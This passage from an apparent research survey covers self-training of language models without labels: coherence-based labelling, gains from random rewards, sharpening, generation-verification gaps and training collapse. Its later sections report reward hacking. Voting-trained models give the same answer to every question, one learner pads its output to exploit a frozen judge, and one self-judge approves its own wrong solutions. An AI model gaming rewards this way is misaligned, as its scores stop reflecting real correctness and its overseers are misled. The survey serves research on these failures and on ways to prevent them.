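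These runs lasted only 58 steps for the smaller models and 117 for the larger ones. *No Free Lunch* (2025) also found that rewards based on a model's internal signals helped early in training but did little for models that had already learned to follow instructions.

### Labels that fit together

A third method asks which set of labels makes most sense as a whole. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, gave a pretrained model a list of claims to label true or false. They scored each possible set of labels as follows:

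score = α × Σ ln P(label | claim, all the other labels) − number of contradictions

The sum is high when the model can easily predict each label from the others, and α sets how much this matters compared with contradictions. For example, the claims might include "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", along with the reverse of each. Marking the two sensible claims true and their reverses false produces no contradictions, and neither does swapping all four labels. But the model assigns the swapped labels a lower probability because it has learned from text what "harmless" means.

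The program starts by giving random labels to about eight claims. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label the model finds most likely, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if it falls, which helps it escape poor solutions. Finally, the researchers train the model on the finished labels.

A Llama model trained this way judged solutions to school maths problems with 77.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 78.1 per cent for a model trained on correct labels. On a test about common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9 and 92.0 per cent. When the task was to judge which of two answers was more helpful and harmless, the method reached 68.0 per cent, compared with 65.5 per cent for training on labels by individual people.

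Wen and colleagues were suspicious of results this good, so they repeated the experiment with a copy of the data that contained no labels. One of them also replicated it independently with different code and a Claude model. They then added random errors to correct labels to test whether any labels of similar accuracy would have worked. The model's own labels worked considerably better. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

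The method did no better than chance when the researchers secretly preferred whichever of two poems mentioned the sun, because the model had learned a concept of good poetry but nothing about their private taste. They also had to supply the rule against contradictions. Without it, the search almost always gave every pair of answers in the helpfulness task the same label.

They then used a version of the method to train a reward model from Claude 4 Sonnet, and used that model to train an assistant. On average, the assistant matched one trained with a reward model based on human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and programming. The scores came from a third reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, rather than directly from human judges.

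### Gains from random rewards

An improvement in a model's score doesn't show that the model learned anything about the subject from the reward. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which contain no useful information, raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, rewarding wrong answers by 24.1, and rewarding only the format by 13.8.

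*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, notes that the gains from random rewards mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME, and that Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. It describes three competing explanations.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to a side effect of the training algorithm, which limits how much each update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1 but fall only to 0.72, while a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Random updates can therefore favour what the model already tends to do. Qwen often wrote out computer code as part of its reasoning, and its answers to these problems were more accurate when it did. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a commentary by one of the researchers,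 reports that the share of answers containing code rose from about 65 per cent to more than 90 per cent under spurious rewards.

Another explanation is that Qwen had seen the test, MATH-500. Given the first 60 per cent of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards activate memorised answers. On a newer test that Qwen can't have memorised, only rewards for correct answers produced stable gains.

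Other researchers think the side effect is too small to explain the result, and that the result depends instead on how strong the model already was. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that under random rewards, the limit on updates mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. The studies used different prompts, settings and models, so they don't settle which explanation is right.

The starting score may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained with reinforcement learning should at least beat the original model given a good prompt, since prompting requires no training. If a better prompt produces much of the gain, the model already had the ability before training.

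An experiment in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) supports the view that the information comes from the model and the prompt. The paper trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The result depended strongly on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the tokens, even though there was no problem to solve.

### Old knowledge or new ability

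The experiments with random rewards and poems fit the idea that self-training mostly draws out knowledge a model already has. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) calls this sharpening, which means shifting the model towards responses it already rates highly. The model may have knowledge that is hard to use in a single attempt, and sharpening makes it easier to use.

That knowledge originally came from outside the model. During pretraining, the model predicted the next token in text written mostly by people, and the actual next token was the ground truth. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) therefore describes the whole process as semi-supervised, even though its last stage uses no labels. The experiments show that a model can improve without a new outside signal, but they don't show that it can learn without one from the beginning.

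It is harder to establish whether self-training also adds new abilities. A trained model could beat the initial vote just by having better habits. A stronger test is to let the original model try each problem many times. If it has a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem, its chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or 96 per cent. A trained model that solves this problem every time has become more reliable, but the original could already solve it. Wen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yang Yue and others, who found that with enough attempts, pretrained models do as well as or better than versions trained further with verifiers.

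This test can also detect abilities that a model loses through sharpening. In the voting example, the original model would almost certainly answer the second question correctly at least once in ten attempts, but after ten rounds of training its chance of doing so would be about 10 per cent.

The boundary between old and new abilities isn't always clear. A model might know two facts, work out a third from them, and then learn to use the third directly. No new information has entered the model, but it can now do something it previously did only rarely. To show that self-training creates abilities in a stronger sense, researchers would need a test newer than the original model's training data, on which the self-trained model solves problems that the original never solves in a very large number of attempts. None of the gains described above has met this standard.

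### When checking is easier than producing

A model can learn from its own judgment if it is better at recognising a right answer than at producing one. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. For example, a route might have to visit 20 towns once each and return to the start, using only existing roads. Checking a proposed route means looking up 20 roads, but there are about 60 million billion possible routes to search. In experiments reported in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), a language model learned to check such routes accurately without learning to produce them. It learned to check them from labelled examples, though, rather than by itself.

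Suppose a model's answers are right 30 per cent of the time, and it approves 80 per cent of its right answers and 20 per cent of its wrong ones. Then 24 per cent of all its answers are right and approved, and 14 per cent are wrong and approved. About 63 per cent of the approved answers are therefore right, so training on them should help.

The gosling's detector had to meet the same condition, but it is harder to meet when one model both produces and checks the answers. A model that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia will probably approve that answer too. When it makes the same errors in checking as in answering, asking it again adds no information. Redoing a calculation by another method is more promising, because the second method might fail in different places.

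The measured gap varies with the model and the task. *Mind the Gap* (2024) found no positive gap for several small models, including Llama-2 7B, with nearly any method of checking. Medium and large models had a positive gap if they reasoned in writing before judging an answer. The gap also grew with pretraining compute when measured relative to the model's remaining room for improvement, but not in absolute terms. This again suggests that useful self-judgment depends on earlier learning.

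There is less to check in a factual answer than in a calculation. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an earlier study that found no gap between how well Qwen-2 answered factual questions and how well it checked the answers, but argues that a gap exists for some facts. It also cites tasks on which models are better at producing answers than at checking them.

Training can also close the gap in accuracy between the vote and a single attempt. Once all 64 attempts agree, the two are equally accurate, and the model learns nothing more because every attempt gets the same reward.

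### What happens in longer training

If training continues on a large supply of new questions, making answers agree can become easier than making them correct. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a voting reward on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, its accuracy on other tests rose as fast as it did when the reward was based on correct answers. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward suddenly jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which maximises the reward because its attempts always agree.

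*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a Qwen model that, after 846 steps of training on science questions, correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar but gave its final answer as 0. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel, and it got the full reward both times.

The damage depends on the reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compared models before and after they collapsed on maths. Models trained by voting still did about as well as before on programming and general knowledge, apparently because they had corrupted only the final answer. Models trained on measures of confidence got worse at those tasks too.

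Shafayat and colleagues suggest that the AIME experiments didn't collapse in this way because they used only 30 questions. The model can settle on a separate answer for each, and the rewards then stop changing it. With thousands of new questions, the rewards keep pushing the model towards greater agreement until it gives the same answer to every question. The stability that Zuo and colleagues observed on small tests is therefore weak evidence that voting could support open-ended learning.

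*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that every tested method that relied on the model's own confidence or agreement eventually failed, whatever the settings. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) suggests that a large enough bonus for varied answers can prevent collapse. In one of its experiments, a small model answered 64 multiple-choice questions and mostly settled on the same letter for all of them. A bonus large enough to prevent collapse was sometimes too small to reverse it. The bonus also doesn't indicate which answer is right.

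Fixing the labels in advance also helps. When Shafayat and colleagues took all the votes from the original model and stored them, training remained stable and worked about as well. But when Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of their model to judge confidence, the learner began after about 100 steps to raise its score by adding an easy, already solved problem to the end of its answer. A frozen judge can be exploited this way because it has to score new text, which the learner can adapt, whereas stored answers stay the same whatever the learner writes.

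A small amount of outside information can help a lot. Shafayat and colleagues could choose a good time to stop training by checking the model's answers against the correct ones for 1 per cent of the problems. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model judged its own solutions and eventually learned to write wrong solutions that it would approve. Giving the judge the correct answers for 1 per cent of the questions prevented this collapse. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses an outside tool to check answers before the vote, so that a popular wrong answer doesn't automatically become the label.
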